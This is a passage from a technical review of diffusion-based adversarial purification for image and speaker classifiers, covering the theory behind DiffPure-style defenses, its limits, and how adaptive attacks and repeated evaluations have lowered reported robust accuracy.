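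*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* compares full AudioPure with its forward noising alone, and the results at first seem to count against this account. An attack designed without regard to the purifier raised the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, from 1.25 to 69.35 percent. Full AudioPure lowered it to 3.85 percent, and forward noising alone lowered it to 4.05 percent. Scaling down the recording without adding noise had no effect.

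When the attacker computed gradients through the defense, however, the error rate was 10.40 percent with AudioPure and 41.60 percent with Gaussian noise alone, though both distorted the recordings by about the same amount. Noise alone was therefore enough to disrupt perturbations that weren't designed to withstand it, but denoising helped a great deal against those that were. Contraction would produce this difference, but so would a denoiser that only made useful gradients harder to find, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

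### Do other purifiers reverse perturbations?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, asked a similar question about blurring filters, JPEG compression and several diffusion purifiers. They shifted every pixel value of an image up or down at random by 16/255, using five different random patterns. For each pattern, they averaged ten purifier runs and compared the result with the average output for the unchanged image. In some places the output hardly changed, so the purifier had removed the perturbation. In many more places the output shifted in the same direction for every pattern, although the input had shifted both up and down. They concluded that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation and mostly suppress or redirect it.

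The conclusion agrees with the distances that Liu and Wei measured, but chance may account for part of this pattern in diffusion purifiers. All five comparisons use the same average for the unchanged image, and averaging ten runs does not remove its random error. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 3.282 corresponds to about 15/255 per pixel value, so an average of ten runs would still be off by almost 5/255, while Wang and colleagues counted any movement above 2/255. If the six averages differed only by chance, the one for the unchanged image would be the highest or lowest in a third of all places, and all five movements there would have the same direction.

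Their attack results are more informative about which perturbations survive. They optimized perturbations of up to 4/255 through a simplified DDIM purifier with three denoising steps, then tested them unchanged on other purifiers. Against DiffPure, 63.6 percent of these perturbations succeeded, compared with 6.0 percent of those made without regard to purification. The perturbations made through DDIM also succeeded against JPEG compression 82.2 percent of the time. If every purifier preserves the directions in which natural images vary most, a perturbation that survives one should often survive the others. But Wang and colleagues did not check whether their perturbations lie in those directions.

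A purifier designed for strong contraction would be a more direct test, and Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, come close to one. Their method is deterministic and uses a score network to move an image toward a nearby peak of the density of natural images. Ideally, all inputs around the same peak end up at the same point, which would be a compression rate of zero. The method adds a little noise of size σ to a candidate image and looks for the candidate that the network reconstructs best on average. For small σ, with s as the score and d as the number of pixel values, the normalized reconstruction error is approximately

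d + σ²‖s(x)‖² + 2σ²·∇·s(x).

The second term favors points where the score is zero. The third favors points where the score's divergence is strongly negative, the property Liu and Wei connect with contraction.

On CIFAR-10, Hoang and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 69.08 percent against an attacker who knows all the method's fixed noise, with a clean accuracy of 85.68 percent. When the method searched a smaller region around the input, robust accuracy fell to 48.17 percent and clean accuracy rose to 91.18 percent. Both robust accuracies are far above the 23.7 percent for DDPM, but the comparison is unfair because Hoang and colleagues also trained the classifier on purified images, and their attack treated the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged instead of computing its actual gradients. In tests by Wang and colleagues, an attack with the same shortcut succeeded against DiffPure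 only 15.8 percent of the time, while the attack they developed succeeded 63.6 percent of the time. An attack with exact gradients and a measurement of the compression rate would show how much of the 69 percent is due to contraction.

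## What a falling divergence does and does not prove

The accounts based on resampling, secret noise and contraction all explain DiffPure's robustness without relying on the falling divergence. Theorem 3.1 is still correct, so the disagreement is about what follows from it. The theorem shows that the divergence between two populations of images falls, but not by how much. A defender needs to know how much difference remains at t*, and whether a particular image keeps its label.

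### A fall without a speed

Very little in the theorem is specific to diffusion, because the data-processing inequality covers any process that treats clean and attacked images alike. For example, a machine could pass on 90 percent of images untouched and replace the rest with random static. Each pass would lower the total variation distance by exactly 10 percent and the KL divergence by at least 10 percent, but the machine would never remove a perturbation from an image. An attack that fools the classifier would still succeed whenever the image got through, and otherwise the classifier would receive static that contains no information about the correct label.

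*ECLIPSE* (2024) applies the same theorem to poisoned training data, where an attacker alters images before a network learns from them. These alterations include coarse patterns as well as fine ones. The paper concludes that continuously added noise will eventually absorb any bounded perturbation, but the theorem doesn't determine how much noise that takes.

The starting divergence may be infinite. Natural photographs probably fill only a thin part of pixel space, and an attack that moves every image slightly off it leaves no overlap between the clean and attacked populations. The KL divergence is then infinite and the total variation distance is 1, however small the perturbations are. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) notes that Gaussian noise makes the divergence finite for data with sufficiently light tails. Images meet this condition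 because their pixel values are bounded. But the divergence can fall from infinity to a finite value that is still large.

We can bound what remains by pairing each clean image x with its own attacked version x + d. After noising and rescaling, the two become Gaussian clouds of equal width centered on x and x + d, and the KL divergence between them is ‖d‖²/(2σₜ²). The noised clean distribution is the average of all the clean clouds, and the noised attacked distribution is the average of all the attacked ones. KL divergence is jointly convex, which means that the divergence between two averages is at most the average divergence between the paired parts. Therefore

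KL(pₜ‖qₜ) ≤ E‖d‖² / (2σₜ²).

*Generalization Bounds via Convex Analysis* (2022) proves this lemma for general distributions and uses the pairing that minimizes E‖d‖², which replaces that term with the squared Wasserstein distance. Nie and colleagues do not use the lemma, but it applies to forward noising because rescaling leaves the divergence unchanged. The same argument bounds the total variation distance by the average over pairs of 2Φ(‖d‖/(2σₜ)) − 1, the overlap formula for a single pair.

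For the single pixel from the earlier example, the bound at t = 0.1 is 0.0156 nats and the true value is 0.0154. For a whole CIFAR-10 image with the full change of 8/255 at every pixel value, the bounds are much weaker:

| Time t | Weight of the image, √α(t) | Effective noise σₜ | Bound on KL divergence (nats) | Bound on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 199 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 52 | 1.00 |
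| 0.3 | 0.63 | 1.23 | 4.0 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 3.41 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 0.72 | 0.07 | 13.6 | 0.033 | 0.10 |

*Calculated from the two pairing bounds, with pixel values from −1 to 1.*

At DiffPure's setting of t* = 0.1, the bound on total variation is vacuous. It falls to 0.10 only at t = 0.72, when the noise has destroyed almost all of the image.

These are upper limits, and the true distances may be much smaller. One could hope for a better rate from strong data-processing inequalities, which determine by what factor a given kind of noise must reduce a divergence. Klartag and Ordentlich (2024), in *The strong data processing inequality under the heat flow*, study this for plain Gaussian noise, which is what forward noising amounts to after rescaling. They prove that

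KL(pₜ‖qₜ) / KL(P‖Q) ≤ 1 / (1 + σₜ²/C),

where C is the log-Sobolev constant of the second distribution, here that of the attacked images. This constant is at least as large as the variance in any direction, and it is infinite if the distribution falls into separate pieces. For Gaussians that differ only in their means, like those of the example pixel, the bound is exact.

For photographs, the guaranteed reduction in divergence is almost zero. Suppose the average brightness of a picture varies with a standard deviation of 0.25. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by 0.25 moves an image a distance of 13.9, so C is at least 192. At t = 0.1, the guaranteed reduction is then at most 0.06 percent. Stored image files consist of isolated points, which makes C infinite and the guaranteed reduction zero. Klartag and Ordentlich also cite earlier work that found distributions with finite variance for which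 the best guaranteed factor is exactly 1, meaning no reduction, so no rate of decrease holds for all distributions.

A simple attack shows that the divergence can fall this slowly. Suppose brightness follows a Gaussian, independently of everything else in the picture, and the attacker raises every pixel value by the full budget. The KL divergence starts at 0.03 nats and loses only 0.06 percent of that by t = 0.1. It is small because a slightly brighter photograph is still an ordinary photograph, with almost no contribution from the noise.

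### Equal distributions with every label wrong

Even a divergence of zero doesn't guarantee that purified images keep their labels. *LoRID* notes that its version of the theorem describes purification at the level of distributions, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that a purified image may change class.

In a simple example, 20 equally likely points sit at equal distances around a ring, labeled alternately "cat" and "dog". The attack moves every point one place clockwise. Each place still holds exactly one point, so the attacked distribution equals the clean one. The KL divergence and the total variation distance between them are zero before noising and stay zero afterwards. But each point now sits where a point with the other label was, so a classifier with perfect clean accuracy gets every attacked point wrong.

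No purifier can fix this, because a cat moved by the attack and an unmoved dog at the same place are identical inputs. Any defense labels both "dog" with the same probability. The share of attacked points it gets wrong therefore equals the share of clean points it gets right, so its clean accuracy and robust accuracy always add up to 100 percent.

The argument works again if one compares the distributions class by class, as in the strongest version of the wash-out argument. Let P′_c and Q′_c be the distributions of clean and attacked images of class c after noising to t*, and let π_c be the share of that class. For any denoiser and any classifier, and any attack chosen before the noise,

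clean accuracy − robust accuracy ≤ Σ π_c · TV(P′_c, Q′_c).

On the ring, clean cats and attacked cats are in different places, so without noise the distance between them is 1 and the inequality allows a complete loss of accuracy.

The chain rule that *LoRID* uses for steps in time also shows what the comparison of whole populations leaves out. Applied to classes instead, it gives

Σ π_c · KL(P′_c‖Q′_c) = KL(P′‖Q′) + E[ KL(p(c | z) ‖ q(c | z)) ],

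where the average is over noised clean images z. The last term measures how differently one would guess the class of a noised image depending on whether one assumed clean or attacked images. Theorem 3.1 holds within each class too, so the left-hand side also falls with noise. If the whole left-hand side is small, robust accuracy must stay close to clean accuracy. The usual form of the argument, however, refers only to the first term on the right.

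The pairing bounds also apply to the class-by-class comparison, because an image and its attacked version have the same true class. The last column of the table therefore also gives a limit on the loss of accuracy. At t = 0.5, no attack within the budget can push robust accuracy more than 39 points below clean accuracy. At t = 0.1, the bounds do not limit the loss.

A defender of the original argument could reply that real classes are not packed together like the points on the ring. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set is 0.212 apart, almost seven times the usual budget of 0.031. The smallest distance between a test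 image and a training image of another class is 0.220. For a subset of ImageNet, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy pictures, the smallest distance in the training set is 0.180, and the budget is 0.005.

Yang and colleagues also prove that such separation makes robust classification possible. If all classes are at least 2r apart, an image attacked within a budget of r is at most r from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, at least r from every other class. A classifier that picks the nearest class is therefore right on both clean and attacked images.

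Separation between the classes rules out the ring and repairs the argument for populations that are already close before any noising. The attack budget is too small to move an image onto a clean image of another class, so an attacked image that coincides with a possible clean image must coincide with one of its own class. If the total variation distance between P and Q is 0.05, at least 95 percent of attacked images coincide with possible clean images, and a classifier that is right on all possible clean images also classifies those attacked images correctly.

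Adding noise brings the clean and adversarial distributions closer together, but purification can then change an image by more than the smallest gap between classes, which is 0.212 on CIFAR-10. In measurements by Liu and Wei, the largest change in any pixel value grew from 0.031 before purification to 0.316 after it with DDPM, and to 0.242 with DDIM. A purified image can therefore look entirely natural and still belong to another class. Most pairs of images from different classes are much further apart than 0.212, so this comparison doesn't show how often that happens.

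Yang and colleagues add that they measured data sets, not the distributions behind them, so closer pairs may exist but be too rare to appear in the test set. Even if a robust classifier exists, the available data may not be enough to learn it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) studies a family of distributions for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple learning algorithm reaches perfect accuracy on unattacked data. It argues that learning to be robust can still require more data.

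### One image at DiffPure's settings

DiffPure's CIFAR-10 model comes from *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020). According to *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022), that work uses the same noise schedule and pixel range as the calculations so far, so σₜ is 0.340 at t* = 0.1. A perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full budget of 0.0627 has a length of 0.0627 · √3072 = 3.48. After noising, the distributions for a single image and its attacked version are therefore centered 10.2 standard deviations apart.

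At this distance the two distributions hardly overlap. Someone who knew both images and saw one noised result would mistake one for the other about once in six million tries. A single pixel value is almost useless as evidence, because its noise is more than five times as large as the perturbation, a shift of only 0.18 standard deviations. But the evidence from all 3,072 values adds up to 0.18 · √3072, or about 10 standard deviations.

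The centers are closer in DiffPure's test with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 and t* = 0.075, at 3.9 standard deviations apart, and the total variation distance is 0.95. On ImageNet with t* = 0.15, the same schedule would leave the centers about 23 standard deviations apart if every pixel value changed by 4/255.

The distributions of whole populations can still be close. The observer who is almost never wrong knows the original photograph and can subtract it, which someone who sees a noised picture of an unknown scene cannot do. In the brightness example, the perturbation has the full length of 3.48, so an observer who knows the image can almost always tell it from its brightened version after noising. Across the population, brightness has a standard deviation of 13.9 in the same units, and the total variation distance between the noised original and brightened populations is only 0.10. The populations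 are close because the brightened version of one photograph resembles another unmodified photograph. If that other photograph has a different label, the problem is the same as on the ring.

The attack can fail even when the two clouds are almost completely separate. Separation means that some test can tell the clouds apart, and the best test measures the noised image along the direction of d. A denoiser and classifier that react little to that direction will give both clouds the same label.

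Nie and colleagues provide evidence of this in an appendix. They computed perturbations against the classifier alone and then ran the attacked images through DiffPure. Robust accuracy was 89.6 percent, about the same as the clean accuracy of 89.0 percent. When they computed perturbations through the whole defense under the same budget, robust accuracy fell to 70.6 percent. If both attacks use most of the budget, they move the cloud of noised images about equally far from the clean one, so the difference in accuracy must come from how the denoiser and classifier respond to each perturbation.

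### A bound that always exceeds the perturbation

Nie and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 does concern single images. It states that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the purified image x̂ satisfies

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖d‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C_δ + γ · C_s,

where γ is half the integral of β from 0 to t*, and

C_δ = √(2n + 4√(n log(1/δ)) + 4 log(1/δ))

for n pixel values. The constant C_s comes from an assumption that the output of the score network is never longer than ½C_s.

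For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, γ is 0.0548. The factor √(e^{2γ} − 1) equals the effective noise level, 0.340. With δ = 0.05, C_δ is 80.9 and the noise term is 27.5, and even with δ close to 1 the noise term is still about 27. The perturbation has a length of at most 3.48. Even without the third term, the bound therefore allows the purified image to be almost nine times as far from the original as the attacked image was.

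Whatever the settings, the bound is never smaller than the length of the perturbation, because that length is its first term and the other two are never negative. *Diffusion Models Demand Contrastive Guidance for Adversarial Purification to Advance* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) and *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) both point this out. The bound is smallest at t* = 0, where there is no purification. So although it can limit how much purification damages an image, it doesn't show that purification removes any of the perturbation.

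The bound is also far from tight. Liu and Wei's measured distance for DDPM with 100 steps is 7.3 on the scale from −1 to 1, less than a quarter of the sum of the bound's first two terms. The proof counts the noise from the forward process and from denoising at full size, then adds the largest possible effect of the score as further error, even though the score removes most of that noise.

The assumption of a bounded score is doubtful too. Even a single Gaussian violates it, because its score grows in proportion to the distance from the mean. For noised images, the length of the score is roughly the length of the noise the network predicts, divided by √(1 − α(t)). At t = 0.1, a network that predicts nearly all the noise produces a score of length 172, which makes the third term at least 19.

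The divisor shrinks toward zero as t does. At t = 0.001, within one step of the end of denoising, a network that predicts noise of half the true length produces a score of about 2,600. The third term is then about 290, but no two CIFAR-10 images can be more than 111 apart, so the bound holds trivially.

Bai and colleagues try to prove a theorem about the label itself. Their model has two Gaussian classes centered at μ and −μ, a linear classifier, and a denoiser with the exact score. In many dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to μ, and their attack exploits noise that the classifier has picked up from the training examples. Purification could therefore remove the attack and still preserve the direction that distinguishes the classes. They derive an upper limit on the purification time, which increases with the length of μ, and conclude that purification could restore the label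 if it stays below that limit. As printed, however, the theorem gives an upper bound on how far the purified image points toward its correct class, whereas proving that purification restores the label would require a lower bound.

### Training the denoiser on attacked images

Li and colleagues argue that clean and attacked images still differ noticeably after being noised to t*, and that a diffusion model trained only on clean images is poorly suited to handling the difference. More noise would bring the two distributions closer but would also damage the image's overall structure.

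They first retested DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images with a stronger attack, which used exact gradients averaged over 20 runs at each of 200 steps. Robust accuracy was 45.8 percent, compared with the 71.3 percent they cite from the original evaluation. Doubling the number of runs or steps changed the result by less than half a percentage point.

Together with the class-by-class inequality, this result gives a lower limit on the remaining difference, although Li and colleagues do not draw this inference. The attack lowered accuracy by 44.7 points from 90.5 percent on clean images, so the average total variation distance between noised clean and noised attacked images of the same class must be at least about 0.45, give or take a few hundredths for sampling error. By Pinsker's inequality, the average KL divergence is at least 0.4 nats, so forward noising to t* = 0.1 has clearly not washed out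 this attack.

Their remedy, the adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM), learns to go from noised attacked images to clean ones. During training, the network sees images that contain the perturbation as well as noise. Dividing these by √α(t) gives

x + (σₜ²/σ*²) · d + σₜ · ε,

where σ* is the effective noise at t*. Li and colleagues write the coefficient of d in a longer form that reduces to this ratio. At t*, the whole perturbation is present. When the noise level has dropped to half of σ*, a quarter of the perturbation remains, and at t = 0 it is gone.

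An ordinary diffusion model learns to predict the noise ε. ADBM learns to predict ε + (σₜ/σ*²) · d, which is the difference between the input and the clean image, divided by σₜ. If d is zero, this is ordinary training, so Li and colleagues could start from an existing model. They fine-tuned it for 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the original training.

They found the perturbations by taking three gradient steps against a fixed classifier, with the gradients computed through the denoiser. They kept the diffusion time and the noise constant within each training step, so they didn't need to average over many runs.

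The method benefits from the difference that remains between clean and attacked images after forward noising. If noised clean and noised attacked images had the same distribution within each class, the attack would do no harm on average and the network would have nothing to correct. Because the distributions differ, a network trained on attacked images can learn to recognize and remove the perturbation. Having close distributions within each class is therefore sufficient for robustness but not necessary.

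Li and colleagues prove that, if the denoiser works in one deterministic step, the mean squared distance between the purified and the original image is at most

σ*² · T · L,

where T is the number of forward steps and L is an upper limit on the training loss. With 100 steps, this is about 11.6 times L. Unlike the bound in Theorem 3.2, it goes to zero with the training loss. But the loss itself cannot reach zero, since different clean images can produce the same noised image and no network can know which of them it came from.

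The experiments show a modest improvement. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ADBM only on per-pixel perturbations and tested it on two other kinds as well:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Per-pixel attack | Attack with limited total change | Euclidean attack | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 | 49.1 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 53.5 |
| Adversarial training with generated images | 93.3 | 70.7 | 8.5 | 29.0 | 36.1 |

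*Results on CIFAR-10 in percent, with five deterministic denoising steps for both purifiers. The limit on total change applies to the sum of all absolute changes in pixel values.*

The reported uncertainty is about two points for each purifier, so the gain of 5.5 points against per-pixel attacks is fairly clear, but the gain of 2.5 points against Euclidean attacks is not. ADBM's accuracy under per-pixel attacks is still 44 points below its clean accuracy, compared with 50 for DiffPure. Adversarial training remains far better against the kind of attack it was trained on and far worse against the others.

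The gain depends heavily on how the training perturbations are generated. When Li and colleagues generated them without the classifier, average accuracy under attack was 50.1 percent, only one point above DiffPure. The result was nearly the same when they let the time or the noise vary while searching for a perturbation. The fine-tuned model also protected two other classifiers, including a vision transformer, about as well as models fine-tuned for those classifiers.

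## What an attacker who knows the defense changes

Theorem 3.1 covers adaptive attacks as well as naive ones. An attacker who has studied the purifier and the classifier still produces some distribution Q of attacked images, and Q's divergence from the clean distribution falls under forward diffusion as long as the attacker fixes the perturbations before the defense draws its noise. But the theorem takes Q as given, while in practice the attacker chooses Q after the defender has settled on t*, the denoiser and the classifier.

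### One attack or the worst attack

The theorem has the form "for every Q, the divergence falls". A defender needs a statement of the form "for every Q within the budget, the harm stays below this number". With c again equal to 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, robust accuracy is

E_x [ min_d E_ε[ c(x + d, ε) ] ],

with the minimum taken over all d within the budget. The minimum is inside the average over images, so the attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each picture. Nothing in the theorem refers to this minimum.

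The divergence left by each attack falls with time, so the largest divergence that any attack within the budget can leave also falls. It could still be large, since the pairing bound allows up to 52 nats at t* = 0.1. Even with a good estimate of it, we would not know how much damage an attacker could do, because the attack that leaves the most divergence need not be the one that does the most damage.

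Suppose a defense labels a noised CIFAR-10 image by a weighted sum of its 3,072 pixel values, with weights of equal size and mixed signs. The clean image's sum is two standard deviations of the noise on the correct side of the threshold, so the image gets the right label in 97.7 percent of runs. A perturbation then changes every pixel value by the full budget. If its signs are random, the sum typically shifts by 0.18 standard deviations, which lowers the figure to 96.6 percent when the shift is toward the threshold. If its signs are matched to the weights to push the sum toward the threshold, the sum shifts by 10.2 standard deviations and the label is practically always wrong. Both perturbations have the same length, so the noised versions of the two perturbed images are equally far from the noised clean image in KL divergence and in total variation distance.

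### The denoiser as a second target

The simplest versions of the wash-out and resampling arguments assume the exact score. A real denoiser approximates the score with a network, and the bound by Song and colleagues accounts for the network's errors only on average over noised clean images. An attacker can look for inputs that this average doesn't cover. With 52 nats of divergence, all the noised attacked images could lie in a region that noised clean images reach with probability e⁻⁵², or about 10⁻²³. Training would never sample such a region, so errors there would not show up in the training loss. The bound leaves open whether such an attack exists.

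Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, went after these errors deliberately. Their attack tries to change the label and also to push the intermediate images of the denoising process away from the matching images of forward noising. Their Theorem 1 bounds the total variation distance between noised attacked images and their reconstructions by a sum of terms, one of which grows with the network's score error. They conclude that raising the distance also raises the score error. This only follows if the other terms are small, and one of them is

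√(2 − 2·exp(−‖d‖² / (8(1 − α(t))))).

At t = 0.1 with the full per-pixel budget, it comes to 1.41. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the inequality holds at this setting whatever the score error is. The theorem doesn't establish that the attack works as described, though it may well do so.

Kassis and colleagues argue that no special goal is needed, because an ordinary gradient attack through the whole defense already targets the score network. Their proof starts from the probability F(x) that an input x ends up with a wrong label. Denoising takes a random path to some endpoint x̂, and w(x̂) is the probability that the classifier mislabels that endpoint. Then

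F(x) = ∫ w(x̂) · p(path | x) d(path).

For a given endpoint, w(x̂) is a constant. Changing x can therefore raise F only by making paths with bad endpoints more likely, and the probabilities of the paths depend on the score network. If one describes each path by its noise draws instead, the gradient becomes

∇F(x) = E_noise[ ∇ₓ w(x̂(x, noise)) ].

Expectation over transformation estimates this average, so the standard adaptive attack follows the gradient that shifts the purifier's output distribution toward images the classifier gets wrong.

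The derivation is sound, but it does not use any error in the score, and it holds for any smooth random preprocessing, including plain Gaussian noise with no network. An exact denoiser also responds to its input. In the earlier example with images A and B, moving the attacked image toward B makes B a more likely output, even though B is a natural image. The theorem also describes the attack as modifying the network's parameters, but this is a matter of notation, since the attack changes only the input and the weights stay fixed.

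So the theorem shows that an attacker can change how the purifier behaves, rather than only try to get past a fixed filter. It doesn't prove Kassis and colleagues' claim that attacks drive the outputs away from the distribution of natural images, and it doesn't quantify the loss of accuracy. Their evidence for the damage comes from experiments that record labels, and a wrong label could come either from a network that the attack has made inaccurate or from an accurate one that returns a natural image of the wrong class.

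### Better gradients

Computing a gradient through DiffPure takes a lot of computation and memory because each of the 100 denoising steps is a pass through a large network, and standard software would store the intermediate results of every pass. Nie and colleagues avoided storing them by using the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

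In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim compute the attacker's gradients through a shortened process that removes the same amount of noise as the full defense in fewer steps. They then test the finished image on the full defense. A plain gradient attack that averaged gradients over 20 noise draws left DiffPure with a robust accuracy of 74.38 percent when it used the adjoint method and 46.84 percent when it used the shortened process. AutoAttack left 63.60 percent even with the shortened process, so Lee and Kim recommend the plain attack for random purifiers.

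Checkpointing made exact gradients practical to compute. The attacker stores only the intermediate images and recomputes each step when the gradient passes back through it, which roughly doubles the running time. Li and colleagues used this in the test that gave 45.83 percent accuracy. On the same defense, accuracy was 51.13 percent under the method of Lee and Kim, 71.29 percent under the original method, and 81.40 percent under the shortcut of treating the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. According to Wang, Zheng and colleagues, the shortcut is so weak here because a diffusion purifier makes structured changes even to clean images, whereas blurring and JPEG compression leave an image nearly as it was. The shortcut's gradient therefore has little to do with the real one.

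Small programming errors can be just as damaging. Kassis and colleagues found that a common solver rounds its time values slightly differently from the code that recomputes the steps. In their test on one CIFAR-10 image, the resulting error at t* = 0.1 was as large as the gradient. They corrected this and several other faults, and averaged gradients over as many as 128 noise draws. The random scatter in their gradients fell sharply as the number of draws rose to about 64, although Li and colleagues saw no benefit from using 40 draws instead of 20.

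Du, Hill and Cai (2026) ran the most recent retest of DiffPure in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. They also used exact gradients, and they kept the attacked images to purify each one many times afterwards.

| Evaluation of DiffPure | Gradient through the purifier | Noise draws per step | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
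| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint | 20 | One run | 70.6 |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Shortened process | 20 | One run | 46.8 |
| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | Adjoint, with the extra goal | Several | One run | 46.9 |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Exact | 20 | One run | 45.8 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | 128 | One run | 48.0 |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Exact | 20 | One run | 45.7 |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Exact | 20 | Average of 50 runs | 42.8 |

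*CIFAR-10 with a per-pixel budget of 8/255, in percent. The samples have 256 to 512 images. The classifier is WideResNet-28-10, except perhaps for Li and colleagues, whose starting figure of 71.3 percent matches the larger WideResNet-70-16.*

The single-run figures since 2023 differ by no more than sampling error, which is at least two points for samples of this size. Better gradients caused one large drop, and further refinements have made little difference.

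The DiffAttack figure is the least reliable of them. When Du and colleagues rescored images from that attack, robust accuracy was 55.49 percent with one run and 61.57 percent with 50. They suspect that earlier implementations counted an attack as successful as soon as any run failed. However, Kassis and colleagues came within about a percentage point of the original DiffAttack figure using standard AutoAttack and correct gradients, without the extra goal.

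Results from single runs also vary. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times and measured 48, 57 and 58 percent with one run per image. With 50 runs per image, the three results were 55, 57 and 58 percent.

On 100 ImageNet images, Du and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 22 percent for the ResNet-50 classifier, for which Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93 percent. The gap is too large to be due to chance, even with such a small sample.

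Newer defense papers apply these lessons unevenly. Nguyen and colleagues follow Lee and Kim's protocol with 20 noise draws. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defenses, but still uses it, with full gradients, so that its results can be compared with those for adversarial training.

MimicDiffusion is a defense that generates its output from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as a guide. The starting noise contains no trace of the attack, but the guidance brings the attacked image into every step. Clean and attacked images therefore no longer go through the same process after the noising, so the data-processing inequality gives no protection. MimicDiffusion reported a robust accuracy of 92.67 percent, using gradients that ignored the guidance. When Kassis and colleagues included the guidance in the gradients, a majority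 vote over 128 purified copies was right for only 25.78 percent of attacked images.

### Repeated tries

The single-run figures assume the attacker gets one attempt. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly, for example to a login system, and needs only one success. If the defense fails with probability p on each try, it holds for all M tries with probability (1 − p)ᴹ. At p = 0.1, that is 35 percent for ten tries.

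A test with one run per image cannot measure (1 − p)ᴹ. It records each image as either safe or broken, so its average result is 1 − p, which is larger. An unbiased estimate requires at least M runs per image (their Theorem 2), because (1 − p)ᴹ is a polynomial of degree M in p, and the expected value of anything computed from N runs is a polynomial of degree at most N. This problem affects DiffPure, since 46.3 percent of their attacked images failed in some runs and survived in others.

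Repeated tries also undo part of the noising. The average of ten noised copies of an image keeps all the information the copies contain about it, and has √10 times less noise than a single copy. Ten copies noised to t = 0.1 therefore have the same KL divergence between clean and attacked populations as one copy noised to about t = 0.03. For the example pixel, the divergence rises from 0.015 to 0.14 nats and the total variation distance from 0.07 to 0.21. The theorem still holds, but if the defender allows ten tries, its result has to be evaluated at the lower noise level.

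The attack by Wang, Fu and colleagues also averages the gradient differently. If the noise draws fall into groups with different weaknesses, their gradients partly cancel. The attack estimates which draws share a weakness and gives them more weight. Against DiffPure with WideResNet-70-16, it reduced the share of correct runs to 42.54 percent, compared with 52.73 percent for a plain gradient attack. Robust accuracy was 22.66 percent when a single failure in ten runs counted as a success for the attacker. The same rule lowers accuracy on unattacked images from 90.98 to 76.56 percent, so 76.56 percent is the right baseline for the 22.66.

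Kassis and colleagues repeated the test with their corrected gradients. The standard attack then left 17.19 percent, and the reweighted attack 10.16 percent. They compare the 17.19 percent with an earlier 36.91 percent for the standard attack, but *DiffHammer* reports that number for a different purifier. Its number for DiffPure is 31.05 percent, so correct gradients account for less of the drop than Kassis and colleagues suggest.

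The tests behind these low figures can also overstate an attacker's chance of success. Both teams check ten runs after every step of the attack and keep the worst result, so a 100-step attack tests one image in up to 1,000 runs. If the defense fails on that image in one run out of 200 throughout, the test will almost certainly count the image as broken, yet an attacker with ten submissions would succeed less than 5 percent of the time. An attacker who finds a failure on their own computer can't count on repeating it, because the real defense draws new noise.

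Kassis and colleagues also report a cleaner test, in which they purified only the finished image, 20 times. For the same classifier, 35.16 percent of images survived all 20 runs, although this attack took only 20 steps. For an attacker with a limited number of submissions, the true survival rate probably lies between the two figures. A spam or phishing filter that doesn't track earlier submissions doesn't limit the number of tries.

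### Majority voting

The defender can counter retries by purifying the image several times and returning the most common label. If an image is mislabeled in 30 percent of runs, most of ten purified copies will be mislabeled only about 5 percent of the time, and most of 128 copies less than once in a million. With 128 copies, retrying is pointless because the answer hardly ever changes.

Kassis and colleagues measured the effect for DiffPure with WideResNet-70-16:

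| Purified copies | Under attack, any failure counts | Under attack, majority vote | Unattacked, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 89.1 |
| 10 | 17.2 | 39.5 | 91.0 |
| 128 | 17.6 | 47.7 | 92.2 |

*Accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, for a per-pixel budget of 8/255.*

Voting over 128 copies took 26.5 seconds on their hardware, compared with 5.3 seconds for one copy. On ImageNet, voting over eight copies gave the right label for 30 to 33 percent of attacked images, depending on the classifier.

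Voting gives much higher robust accuracy than counting any failure, but it is less clear whether it beats a single run. The 35.2 percent in the first row comes from an attack that stopped at the first failure, which makes a single run look worse than it is. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring saved images. In their tests, averaging 50 runs lowered robust accuracy from 45.7 to 42.8 percent under the per-pixel attack, but raised it from 70.0 to 77.7 percent against perturbations of limited Euclidean length. The per-pixel attack is stronger, and apparently more of its images fail in most runs, so voting makes errors on those images more likely.

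A large vote also removes the protection from secret noise, because it makes the defense almost deterministic. The averaged gradient that attackers compute is then the right one for attacking it.

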